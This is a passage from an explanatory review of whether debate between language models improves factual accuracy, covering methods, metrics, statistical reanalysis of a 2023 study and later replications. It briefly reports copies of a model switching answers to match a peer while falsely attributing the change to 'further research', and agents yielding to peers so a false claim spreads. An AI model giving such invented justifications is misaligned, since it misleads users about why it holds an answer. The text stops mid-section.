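# Does Debate Between Language Models Make Their Answers More Factual on Uncertain Questions?

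## How the procedures work, and what "factual" and "uncertain" mean in the tests

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods for improving the answers of large language models. A system runs several copies of one model, or several different models, and shows each of them what the others wrote. Each copy or model is called an *agent*. In *peer debate*, agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. In *judged debate*, debaters argue for competing answers and a separate judge, human or model, decides between them. Peer debate attracted interest partly as a remedy for hallucination, which means false statements written in fluent, confident prose. If several copies invent different details, reading one another's answers might expose them. Researchers still disagree about whether it does, especially on questions where the models are uncertain.

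Part of the disagreement comes from what debate is compared with. Debate differs from a single answer in four ways: the system generates several answers, it processes many more tokens (the word pieces that models read and write, and that users pay for), each agent considers the question a second time, and each agent sees the others' answers. Only the last difference is specific to debate, so when debate beats a single answer, the improvement may come entirely from the other three.

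*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of debate separately. Five copies of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test. When the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three separate conditions: without seeing the others' answers, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and reasoning. The most common answer then counted as the group's.

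| Procedure | What it adds | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | nothing | 700 | 75.13% |
| Vote over five answers | more samples | 3,500 | 76.22% |
| Vote after each agent reconsiders alone | a second look | 4,469 | 77.35% |
| Vote after agents see the others' answers | exposure to answers | 4,522 | 77.18% |
| Vote after agents see answers and reasoning | exposure to arguments | 7,019 | 77.35% |

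Full debate scored 2.2 points higher than a single answer, but it gained nothing over agents that reconsidered alone and used 57% more tokens than they did. The experiment covers only identical copies of one model and a single round of exchange, so other debates may well give different results. Still, the effect of a second look is clearly not minor, since agents changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions without seeing their peers' answers. The size of the effect also depends on the wording of the request. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 8.8% of answers changed after a neutral instruction to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit instruction to reconsider.

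### Peer debate on one question

One example question, from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), is "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Given the same instructions each time, a language model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutant. Suppose three agents debate this question for two rounds, following the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023).

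At the start, each agent receives only the question and writes an answer with an explanation. All three run on the same model with the same prompt, but their answers can differ because the software picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. For example, agent 1 might answer G12C while agents 2 and 3 answer G12D.

In the first round of exchange, the software pastes the other two responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. For exam questions, Du and colleagues present the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and tell the agent to examine its own solution along with theirs. Agent 1 now sees two responses that disagree with its own, while agent 2 sees one that agrees and one that disagrees. If agent 1 keeps its answer, G12C, and agent 2 switches to it after reading agent 1's explanation of how the drug binds, the count becomes two to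 one for the right answer.

The second round repeats the step with the latest responses. Agent 3 reads two explanations supporting G12C and switches to it too. A vote on the final answers gives G12C, although a vote on the first answers would have given G12D.

Nothing in the procedure favours the correct answer, and no agent looked anything up. If agent 1 had given in to the others in the first round, the nine responses would have ended in unanimous agreement on the wrong mutant.

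Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put the procedure into symbols. Let x be the question and y(i, t) the answer of agent i after t rounds of exchange. In each round the agent's new answer depends on the question and on R(i, t), the previous answers that it can see, its own among them:

y(i, t) = D(x; R(i, t))

After T rounds, a voting function V turns the N final answers into one:

y(T) = V(y(1, T), …, y(N, T))

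When T = 0, the models exchange nothing and the formula describes a plain vote. Debate adds steps before that vote, so the natural measure of their effect is the accuracy of y(T) minus the accuracy of y(0). This difference combines the effect of seeing peers' answers with the effect of having a second chance to answer.

Papers count rounds differently. Choi and colleagues number the initial answers as round 0, while Du and colleagues label them round 1 in their illustrations, so "three rounds" may mean three exchanges or only two. Some designs let each agent see only a few neighbours' responses, or send every response through a central agent that writes the update. The agents in a *mixed-model team* run on different underlying models.

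### Judged debate on the same question

In a judged debate, the organiser assigns each debater an answer. One argues that sotorasib targets G12C, and the other argues that it targets G12D. They take turns reading and attacking each other's case, and they don't have to reach agreement. A judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. The score is the judge's accuracy, and the obvious comparison is the same judge's accuracy without a debate.

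Debate procedures also differ in purpose. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) separates debate for generating answers from debate for oversight, in which competing arguments help a judge assess answers it might be unable to produce or verify alone. In some oversight experiments, the debaters can read a source article that the judge cannot see. A good result in these experiments may occur because the debaters pass information from the article to the judge, whereas copies of one model debating from memory have no such article to draw on.

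### More computation without exchange

*Majority vote* takes the most frequent of several independent answers. When the answers are samples from one model, researchers also call it self-consistency. On the three opening answers about Sotorasib, it returns G12D. More samples help only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If the model produces G12D six times in ten, a vote over a hundred samples will almost certainly return G12D.

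*Self-correction*, or reflection, shows an agent its own earlier answer and asks for a revision. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave agents the same revision prompt as the debaters but left out the peer responses. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) built their control the same way in *Who Convinced Whom?* and ran it for as many rounds as the debate. These comparisons most cleanly isolate what peers contribute. Bertalanič and Fortuna also had agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer, messier prompt alone can shift answers. They caution that such reasoning may still carry over useful arithmetic steps or formatting.

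An *equal-compute control* gives the comparison method the same number of answers or the same number of tokens as the debate. Matching the number of answers still leaves the debate using more tokens, because its agents keep rereading the transcript. The Sotorasib debate produced nine responses, three at the start and six revisions, so a vote over nine samples would match it by number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares a debate of the same size, with three agents taking three turns each, to a nine-sample vote. The two methods produced nearly the same amount of text, but the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

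### What counts as factual

Most experiments score *accuracy*, the share of questions on which the final answer matches a reference answer. That works for multiple-choice questions and for short answers such as a name or a date. A few datasets recur:

- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions from many school, university and professional subjects.
- CommonsenseQA: multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.
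- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics problems in words, each with a numerical answer.
- Biographies: short written lives of real people, which graders compare with Wikipedia or with facts taken from it.

A biography can be right in one line and wrong in the next, so it needs another measure. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a text into short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each statement against a chosen source:

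claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's score is the average over its responses, excluding refusals. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain specific, checkable statements and their subjects range from famous to obscure.

Claim precision is the share of a text's claims that are supported, regardless of how much the text covers. A biography with seven supported claims out of ten scores 70%, and deleting the three unsupported claims raises the score to 100% without adding any true facts. This matters for debate because Du and colleagues observed that agents tended to drop facts they disagreed on. A shorter, safer text may be better for a reader, but it doesn't mean that the model knows more.

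Du and colleagues scored generated biographies of 524 computer scientists against a list of true facts about each person. They asked ChatGPT, one fact at a time, whether the biography was consistent with that fact, and ignored the facts for which it replied "uncertain". An invented prize that contradicts nothing on the list therefore does not lower the score, a limitation they acknowledge. This score is different from claim precision, although both are sometimes called factual accuracy.

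A bigger problem is that some papers use "factual" loosely enough to include tests of reasoning. Choi and colleagues file MMLU's Formal Logic questions under factual question answering, next to Professional Medicine. Du and colleagues report the legality of chess moves in their table of factual accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna say debate is supposed to filter out hallucinations, then test it on arithmetic and on a selection of MMLU subjects that includes college mathematics and formal logic. Tests of reasoning should be kept separate from tests of knowledge because an agent can check a peer's arithmetic by reworking the steps, but can check a claim like "Sotorasib targets G12D" only if the model already knows some related fact. Gains on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, are therefore weak evidence that debate reduces hallucinated dates and names.

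### Measuring uncertainty

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, which applies to one particular answer, from uncertainty, which is the spread across all possible answers. Debate studies measure both.

*Answer spread* is how far repeated answers to one question disagree. The usual summary is entropy. If a share p(k) of the answers falls on option k, then

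H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

in units of bits. Five agents that split three to two give

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits.

When all five agents agree, H = −(1 × log₂ 1) = 0. Some papers use the natural logarithm, which gives 0.67 for the same three-to-two split. With five answers, H can take only seven values, and the smallest above 0 is 0.72 bits, for a four-to-one split.

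Free-text answers first need to be grouped by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues put two responses in one group when each implies the other, then compute entropy over the groups. Across 30 combinations of model and task, this measure ranked a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over the exact wording.

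Entropy measures how much answers disagree, not whether they are wrong. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it five times out of five and score 0, and a three-to-two split scores 0.97 whether the majority is right or wrong. Entropy also assumes that the answers were produced separately. Once agents have read each other's answers, their agreement may come from copying, and Batra and colleagues estimate that three agents after debate are worth roughly one independent opinion. Answer spread is therefore informative about a question only when the experimenter measures it before the agents see each other's answers.

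*Stated confidence* is the probability or rating a model gives when asked how sure it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) covers both numerical probabilities and verbal expressions of likelihood. Stated confidence can be high even when answer spread is wide. Du and colleagues found that agents gave different answers to the same question while each reported high confidence in its own.

*Token probability* is the probability that the model assigned to the words it produced. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) averages it over the T tokens of an answer,

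U = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | question and earlier tokens),

and prints the result in the other agents' prompts as a cue. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.40 with natural logarithms; a higher score means less certainty. The number mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing. Hu and colleagues add that sampling settings and training on human preferences often skew token probabilities.

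*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) checks this by comparing the percentages that models state with their accuracy, and by asking each question 100 times and comparing an answer's frequency with its accuracy. Confidence and accuracy rose together, but the stated percentages could be much better calibrated.

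### Three senses of "uncertain question"

In the simplest case, the question has one known right answer, but the model doesn't know it or knows it only weakly. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) uses the standard term for this lack of knowledge, epistemic uncertainty. It depends on both the question and the model, so a question that is uncertain for one agent in a mixed-model team may be easy for another. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) stresses this dependence by asking why a particular model cannot answer. Questions about rare subjects are often uncertain in this way. In Min and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's claim precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people it was asked about became more obscure.

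Sometimes the question itself leaves the answer open. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The right response is to ask for the weight, since more medical knowledge would not help. A clear question can also have more than one right answer, as when someone asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War.

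*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 539 factual questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with a key detail missing. When several answers were right, correct responses varied and looked like guesses. When a detail was missing, models usually settled on one reading and answered consistently, which made them look sure. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect detection of bad answers, entropy over meanings scored 0.59 on the single-answer questions and 0.43 on those with several right answers. The score for stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. An experimenter who sorts debate questions by how much the answers vary could therefore label a question with a missing detail "certain", and could count two different right answers as a disagreement for debate to resolve.

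Finally, a question may have no settled answer. Kirichenko and colleagues define answer-unknown questions as those that have no documented, commonly agreed answer and that extra detail would not make answerable. They list subjective questions separately. Debate cannot raise accuracy on answer-unknown questions, because there is no reference answer to match. It can still produce agreement, and a prompt that demands a lettered option gives the models little room to say "nobody knows". Qian ran debates on 50 opinion questions about political and social issues, and so measured only whether the agents' positions moved, not whether they improved. Nearly all the tests that report accuracy use questions with a recorded answer, so their evidence is mainly about facts that somebody knows and the model may not. Whether answer spread or confidence can identify the questions on which debate helps is a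 separate empirical question.

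## The experiments of 2023, and the biography test repeated

The claim that debate makes language models more factual comes from Du and colleagues at MIT and Google, who published their first results in May 2023. They ran peer debates between three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. The copies exchanged answers once, which the team counted as two rounds.

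The researchers tested factual accuracy on three tasks: writing bullet-point biographies of computer scientists, answering 100 MMLU questions, and naming a square to which a given chess piece could legally move. The chess task tests a model's ability to keep track of a board more than its memory for facts. The researchers compared debate with a single answer and with self-reflection. The version they published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 adds a comparison with a majority vote over six answers.

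| Method | Biographies (%) | MMLU (%) | Legal chess moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 29.3 ± 2.6 |
| Self-reflection | 68.3 ± 2.9 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 38.8 ± 2.9 |
| Vote over six answers (added in 2024) | none | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 36.0 ± 2.8 |
| Debate between three copies | 73.8 ± 2.3 | 71.1 ± 4.6 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

Debate scores highest on every task, but some of its leads are much less certain than others. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which show how much a score would typically change with a different sample of questions. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. On MMLU that is √(4.8² + 4.6²) = 6.6 points, so debate's 7.2-point lead over a single answer is only 1.1 standard errors. The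 7.8-point lead on biographies is about 2.5 standard errors, and the 15.9-point lead on chess moves is about 4.

For MMLU this calculation may be too strict, because every method answered the same questions. The percentages fit 62 right answers out of 97 for the single copy and 69 for debate, so the original evidence about exam knowledge is a net difference of seven questions. A sign test uses only the questions on which the two methods differ. If debate corrected seven answers and spoiled none, the probability of a result this lopsided arising by chance would be less than 2%. If debate corrected twelve and spoiled five, the overall scores would be the same, but the probability would be 14%.

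The calculation is probably too generous for the biographies. Du and colleagues built lists of reference facts for 524 computer scientists, but the preliminary code they released writes biographies for only 40. The published errors fit the smaller number better. A score of 66% with an error of 2.2 points implies 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 0.022² ≈ 460 yes-or-no verdicts, fewer than one for each of 524 people. The debate score implies about 370.

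The code also computes the error as if the verdicts were independent. But several verdicts concern the same person, and in a debate the code grades the final biographies of all three copies, which by then resemble one another. If verdicts about one person had a correlation of just 0.1, with ten verdicts per person, the errors would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 1.4 and the lead would shrink from 2.5 standard errors to about 1.8. The true correlation is unknown, and using the same people for both methods tends to reduce the error in the comparison. The biography result is still the best evidence in the original paper that debate improves factual recall, but a repeat could plausibly have found a much smaller effect.

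### The vote and the self-reflection test

In 2023, Du and colleagues left majority voting out of the factual comparison, saying the responses were "not easily comparable". That is a fair reason for biographies, since six biographies of one person will all differ and none will be the most frequent. It doesn't hold for MMLU, where each answer is a letter from A to D. The debates ended with a majority vote whenever the copies of the model still disagreed.

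In the 2024 version, Du and colleagues partly filled this gap by taking a vote over six answers, the same number that three copies write over two rounds. The vote scored 67.0% on MMLU, a gain of 3.1 points over a single answer, compared with 7.2 points for debate. Debate's lead over the vote is 4.1 points, or about 0.6 standard errors. On chess moves, the lead is 9.2 points, or about 2.3 standard errors. The biographies still have no such comparison, so some of the improvement on the task closest to everyday hallucination could come from the extra computation.

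Du and colleagues added other MMLU tests in the same version, and debate beat the vote in each:

- With GPT-4, debate scored 88% and the vote 84%.
- With a small version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, debate scored 47.7% and the vote 43.3%.
- With GPT-3.5 again, ten copies in debate scored 71%, while a vote over 50 answers scored 67%, no better than the vote over six.

The consistent direction across the three models is some evidence, but the average lead, weighted by precision, is about 4.2 points, or 1.5 standard errors. That calculation treats the three tests as independent, which is optimistic if they share questions. These experiments were too small to settle whether debate beats a vote on exam knowledge.

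Self-reflection scored 6.2 points below a single answer on MMLU, probably because the self-reflecting copies mostly did not reason again in writing, rather than because a second look is useless without other agents' answers to read. Du and colleagues report that a single MMLU answer averaged 91.7 tokens, and that self-reflection averaged 97.2 tokens for the first and second answers together. The second answer therefore averaged five or six tokens, enough for a letter and almost nothing else. The prompt asked the copy to double-check its answer and give the final letter. The debaters' prompt asked them to examine the solutions, and they reasoned again in writing, with revisions that averaged roughly 84 tokens.

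A later experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna supports this reading. They gave lone agents the same revision prompt as debaters and got the opposite ranking on hard MMLU questions. Self-correction beat debate by 66.7% to 60.7% with a Qwen model, 65.3% to 62.0% with a Ministral model and 47.7% to 45.0% with a Llama model. These models are small and differ from GPT-3.5 in many ways, but the result makes it hard to attribute self-correction's poor score in 2023 to the absence of peers.

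The comparison between debate and self-reflection was fairer for the biographies. Both prompts call for a close examination and an updated bullet-point biography, but only the debate prompt includes the other copies' drafts. Debate scored 5.5 points higher than self-reflection, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. This is the closest the original work comes to measuring how the other copies' drafts affect a long factual text, and it is only weak evidence that they help.

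The reasoning in the other answers may also matter. When Du and colleagues showed debaters only each other's final answers, the MMLU score fell from 71.1% to 63.0%, slightly below the score of a single answer. This drop is again only about 1.2 standard errors. In the much larger experiment by Hao and colleagues, showing the reasoning made almost no difference.

### Facts the model was unsure of

Du and colleagues observed that copies of the model tended to give different answers when the model was unsure of a fact. Once the copies read one another's answers, they quickly agreed on a single answer, which was generally more accurate but not always right. When all the copies gave the same answer from the start, it was very hard to persuade one of them to change it. Du and colleagues suggest that how easily a model is persuaded could measure how confident it is about a fact.

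The paper's example of an uncertain fact is the birthplace of the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez. One copy of the model answered Spain and the other Havana, Cuba. After the exchange, both answered Cuba and attributed the answer to "further research". Neither copy could do research. One had changed its answer to match the other's, so its explanation is not evidence for the answer.

The biography debates show the same thing on a larger scale. One that Du and colleagues print is about Stephen Bourne, who wrote the Bourne shell, a program for typing commands to the Unix operating system. In the first drafts, one copy also credited Bourne with creating bash, a later shell written by Brian Fox, and the other did not mention bash. After a single exchange, both biographies said Bourne had a part in creating it. The copies had also given different dates for one award, 2001 and 1999, and both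 settled on 1999. Only one draft had listed an award from the engineering society IEEE, and neither final biography included it.

The false claim about bash spread even though the copies could have doubted it because only one of them had made it. This complicates Du and colleagues' explanation for the better biographies, that agents disagree on uncertain facts and then leave them out. A claim that appears in only one draft is harder to recognize as a disagreement than contradictory dates are, because the other copy may just have written about something else. When that copy reads the claim, it may treat it as a useful addition.

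The third observation suggests a limit on debate, because if all copies share a misconception, none of them gives the others a reason to doubt it. Du and colleagues found debates in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one. However, the examples in their main text are arithmetic and school mathematics problems, which a copy can check by redoing the steps, and a birthplace can't be checked that way.

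These observations fit how sampling works, and they inspired much of the later research on uncertainty. But they come from examples, and Du and colleagues did not report the gain separately for questions with different levels of uncertainty. The average gain in the table could come mostly from uncertain facts, or from correcting occasional errors on facts the model usually gets right.

Du and colleagues' biography code removes some of the most uncertain cases. It skips any biography that is a single line shorter than 400 characters because, according to a comment in the code, a one-line reply means the model doesn't know the person. This sensibly avoids grading refusals as biographies, but it also leaves out people about whom the model replies that it lacks information, and keeps those about whom it writes at length, whether or not it has much information about them.

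### How the biography grader works

ChatGPT graded each biography against the reference facts one at a time, with "yes", "no" or "uncertain" as its possible verdicts on whether the two were consistent. Since the "uncertain" verdicts drop out, the score is

score = yes ÷ (yes + no)

The word "consistent" is ambiguous when a biography omits a fact. Suppose a biography doesn't mention where someone studied, and a grader is asked whether it is consistent with the fact that the person studied in San Diego. "Yes" is defensible because the biography doesn't contradict the fact, but some graders will answer "no" because the biography doesn't include it. "Uncertain" is perhaps the best answer.

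Take a biography and ten reference facts. The biography states five of the facts correctly, contradicts one and omits four. The score depends on what the grader does with the omissions:

| Verdict on omitted facts | Yes | No | Uncertain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| "Uncertain" | 5 | 1 | 4 | 83% |
| "Yes" | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |

If a researcher replaced the first grader with a stricter one, which gives a verdict only when the biography addresses the fact, the score would rise from 50% to 83% with no change to the text. Replacing the third grader with the stricter one would lower the score from 90% to 83%. A score from this test therefore means little without knowing how often the grader answered "uncertain", and scores from different graders are not comparable.

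The choice of grader also determines whether agents can raise their score by leaving things out. If the agents deleted the one statement that contradicts a reference fact and added nothing, the second and third graders would now give 100%, while the first would still give 50%.

Token counts suggest that agents may have cut material during the debates. Du and colleagues report about 220 tokens for a single biography and 967 for the three first drafts and three revisions in a debate. If the first drafts were the usual length, the revisions averaged only about 100 tokens each. Part of the shortfall could come from debates that stopped early because the model didn't know the person, and in the Bourne debate the revisions are no shorter than the drafts. A comparison of biographies at equal length would have been much more informative.

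Du and colleagues checked 100 of the grader's verdicts by hand and judged 93 correct. In six of the seven mistakes, ChatGPT answered "no" although the biography was consistent with the fact and only lacked part of it. In the seventh, it accepted a biography that described a dead person as currently employed. The check is reassuring about individual verdicts but less so about the comparison between methods, because a method that produces shorter biographies will more often leave out part of a fact and be wrongly marked "no". In this case the bias would work against debate.

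The result does not depend on the exact wording of the debate prompt. Debate scored 73.8% on biographies with the original prompts and 72.1% when the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase them. This finding does not extend to the grader's prompt.

### An attempt to repeat the test in 2024

In June 2024 a researcher described trying to repeat the biography experiment with newer OpenAI models. The post, *Observations for doing debate with models behind APIs*, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. (An API lets other people's software use a company's models.) Two copies of a model wrote biographies and revised them after reading each other's drafts, but they mostly reproduced each other's text, with little that resembled a debate. The researcher suspected that this agreeableness came from training on human ratings, which tends to reward pleasant and cooperative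 replies.

Du and colleagues report results consistent with this suspicion. After debate, copies of a Llama model with such training agreed on 100% of MMLU questions, compared with 74.3% for copies of a Llama model without it. On school mathematics, the figures were 62.7% and 51.3%. A model that yields to any peer adopts false claims as readily as true ones, so it can't filter out the false ones. Agreement itself isn't a defect, though, since two agents that both find the right answer will also agree.

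*Observations for doing debate with models behind APIs* also reports that different versions of OpenAI's models gave very different scores when they judged the biographies, mainly because some answered "uncertain" far more often than others. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was the most lenient grader and answered "yes" most of the time. After the researcher added one sentence to its prompt, asking for "uncertain" when a biography neither supports nor refutes a fact, it became the model that answered "uncertain" most often. The same sentence hardly changed the answers of the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

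In the example above, that one sentence amounts to a move from the third row of the table to the second. The post shows that nobody can check the 2023 gain by running the same procedure on OpenAI's later models, because both the model writing the answers and the model grading them will have changed. In 2023 the same model version did both jobs, which at least kept the grader constant across methods. The post is an informal report rather than a controlled comparison of debate with a single answer, so it doesn't show that the gain was an artefact.

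### The biography test with 23 newer models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (September 2026) repeats the biography test on a much larger scale, with 23 open-weight models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Anyone can download and run these models, and because their files don't change, other researchers can repeat the experiment exactly. Each model wrote biographies of 40 notable computer scientists under three conditions: alone, in a debate between three agents over three rounds, and in nine independent attempts. The study also compares debate with voting on exam and mathematics questions, which the next section covers.

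The researchers graded in the opposite direction from Du and colleagues. They started from the biography and checked its claims against a reference article, rather than starting from a list of facts. Software split each biography into claims at the bullet points. Three judge models, none of which took part in the debates, labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Two of the judges come from OpenAI and agree closely with each other, so the researchers averaged those two before combining them with the third, Google's Gemma. The score is

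supported ÷ (supported + contradicted)

which is claim precision among the verifiable claims only. It is more forgiving than the measure of Min and colleagues, which counts every unsupported claim against the model.

Single biographies scored 54.6% and debate 55.6%. The nine independent biographies, pooled, scored 64.6%.

The one-point gain from debate depends on a single model. Precision rose for 13 of the 23 models and fell for 10. Ministral-3-8B rose by far the most, from 31.4% to 55.9%. The average change over the other 22 models is almost exactly zero, though some of them changed a good deal. A Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters gained 12.3 points, and the smallest Qwen model lost 15.2. With only 40 people and one biography of each in the single condition, some of this variation is surely noise. There is no sign of the general improvement that GPT-3.5 showed in 2023.

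#### What the pooled score measures

The figure of 64.6% seems to show that nine independent attempts produce a much better biography than a debate. It can't show that, because the nine attempts never became one biography. For each person, the researchers put the claims from all nine texts together and computed one precision:

pooled precision = (s₁ + … + s₉) ÷ (v₁ + … + v₉)

where s is the number of supported claims in a text and v the number of verifiable ones. Nothing in this procedure selects the better claims. With multiple-choice questions, a vote over nine answers discards the minority answers and returns one letter to the user. The pooled biographies keep everything, right or wrong.

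Pooling can still raise the score, because it gives more weight to texts with more verifiable claims. Suppose one biography has 9 supported claims out of 10, and another has 0 out of 2. The average of their scores is 45%, but pooling the claims from the same two texts gives 9 out of 12, or 75%. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* acknowledges in its appendix that part of the margin comes from this mechanism, since one atypical draft has little influence on a pool of nine. Of the 10-point advantage over a single biography, it attributes 2 points to the wider range of sampling temperatures (settings that control how random the word choice is) and 8 to the larger number of texts, though the 8 points partly reflect eight models whose single biography was atypical.

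The prompts differed too. The single agent was asked to double-check its answer, which may have made some biographies worse, while the nine independent biographies were first drafts. So the pooled 64.6% is not comparable with the 54.6% for one text, and the difference doesn't show that a user can gain ten points of precision by generating nine biographies.

The researchers regard the comparison between debate and the nine drafts as more robust, because the debate score also pools several texts, the three agents' final biographies. The drafts lead by 8.9 points and scored higher for 21 of the 23 models. Debate won the other two by less than half a point. This is the strongest evidence in the study that reading other biographies makes an agent's own biography less precise, and it fits the way the claim about bash spread in the Bourne debate. But a pool of nine still evens out bad drafts better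 than a pool of three. Comparing the scores of the debaters' three first drafts with those of their three final ones would separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of pooling. Without that comparison, the size of the harm is uncertain, though its direction is fairly consistent.

#### What the score leaves out

Most claims in these biographies did not affect the score. The reference articles are short, so the judges could label only about 18% to 28% of the claims as supported or contradicted, depending on the judge, and the rest were unverifiable. The score therefore doesn't show whether debate removes or adds inventions about things the article doesn't cover. The 2023 grader also could not detect inventions that contradicted none of the reference facts.

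Refusals also distort the ranking of models. LFM2.5-1.2B, one of the smallest models in the test, had the highest score for a single biography, 87.3%. The score counts only what a model writes, and models in this family declined to write about as many as 10 of the 40 people in some conditions. Declining to write about an unfamiliar person is good behaviour, and it raises precision. But a debate in which agents persuade one another to answer could lower precision while adding true claims.

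The choice of judge matters even more than the 2024 post suggested. The researchers also graded the biographies fact by fact, in the direction that Du and colleagues used. The same texts scored 78.9% with Gemma as the judge and 52.2% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. That 26.7-point gap is more than three times the gain from debate in 2023.

Using the same judge for two methods cancels out any uniform difference in generosity between judges, but the choice of judge can still change the result. The study also had debates in which the agents played eccentric characters, such as a pirate captain or a Zen master. Precision fell by 7.4 points with these characters when Gemma graded the claims, but there was no significant loss when either OpenAI judge did. Two research groups using different judges could therefore have reported a clear harm and no effect from the same biographies. On individual claims,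 Gemma and the OpenAI judges agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the two OpenAI judges scored 0.76 with each other. No human graded the claims, so it's unclear which judge was more accurate.

Few other studies test debate on long written answers. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025) uses the biography task for 100 computer scientists, with GPT-3.5 as the grader, but it aims to estimate how much each agent contributes by removing agents from the debate one at a time. This can show which agent is weak, but not whether the group writes a more accurate biography than one agent would alone. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), agents debate whether the claims in an existing long text are true, so the study uses debate to grade text rather than to write it.

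## Debate compared with voting at equal cost

Questions with short answers allow a cleaner test than biographies do, because voting and debate both end in a single answer and researchers can compare them directly using the same amount of computation. If debate still scores higher, reading other agents' answers must add something that extra independent answers don't. Most experiments that make this comparison find little or no advantage for debate. A few find one, and in several cases the gap between the methods shrank or reversed once researchers fixed problems with cut-off or unreadable answers.

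### What "equal cost" can mean

Researchers can match two procedures by the number of answers they generate, the tokens they write, the tokens they read or the time they take. How far these measures diverge depends on how much the debating agents reread. Suppose N agents answer a question of q tokens and then revise their answers k times. Each answer is L tokens long, and each revision prompt contains the question and the latest answers of all N agents. The debate then uses

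tokens written = N(k + 1)L

tokens read = N(k + 1)q + kN²L

A vote over the same number of answers writes as many tokens as the debate but reads only N(k + 1)q. The debate reads an additional kN²L tokens, which grows with the square of the team size because every agent reads every other agent's answers. With three agents, two revisions, a 100-token question and 300-token answers, both procedures write 2,700 tokens, but the vote reads 900 and the debate 6,300. In total, the debate uses 2.5 times as many tokens as the vote with three agents and six times as many with ten.

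*Beyond Symmetric Agents* gives measured costs for its debates, in which three agents write three answers each, as multiples of the cost of a nine-answer vote:

| What researchers count | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tokens written | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Tokens written and read | 3.51 | 3.80 |
| Time on the researchers' own computer | 1.74 | 1.82 |

Matching the number of answers favours debate, because it doesn't count the tokens that agents reread. Matching total tokens favours the vote, which could draw about 32 answers with the tokens used in one MMLU debate. Matching time also favours the vote, because a computer can generate independent answers in parallel, while debating agents have to wait for each round to finish. Debates and votes usually write about the same number of tokens, but on the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond, debates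 wrote only about 0.6 times as many as the vote, because agents that had read their peers' answers reached a conclusion sooner.

Bertalanič and Fortuna report how many tokens a small Qwen model read and wrote on hard MMLU questions. Debate read 15,089 tokens per question and wrote 2,312, while agents that revised alone read 3,391 and wrote 2,779. Debate therefore wrote 0.83 times as many tokens but used 2.8 times as many in total. Commercial providers usually charge less for a token read than for a token written, so the price ratio falls between these two figures. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, debate costs about 1.5 times as much as revising alone.

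The number of answers in the vote probably affects token use more than accuracy, because adding answers soon stops improving the result. In the test by Du and colleagues, a vote over 50 answers scored no better on MMLU than a vote over six. Giving the vote 32 answers instead of nine would make the comparison fairer in tokens, but it might not change the score much.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

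Choi and colleagues ran debates between five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and between five copies of Llama 3.1-8B, two small open models. They took a vote over the five opening answers, let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own, and then took another vote. After two rounds of revision, a debate has generated 15 answers, three times as many as the opening vote used. The comparison therefore favors debate, and if the two methods are equally accurate, voting is more efficient.

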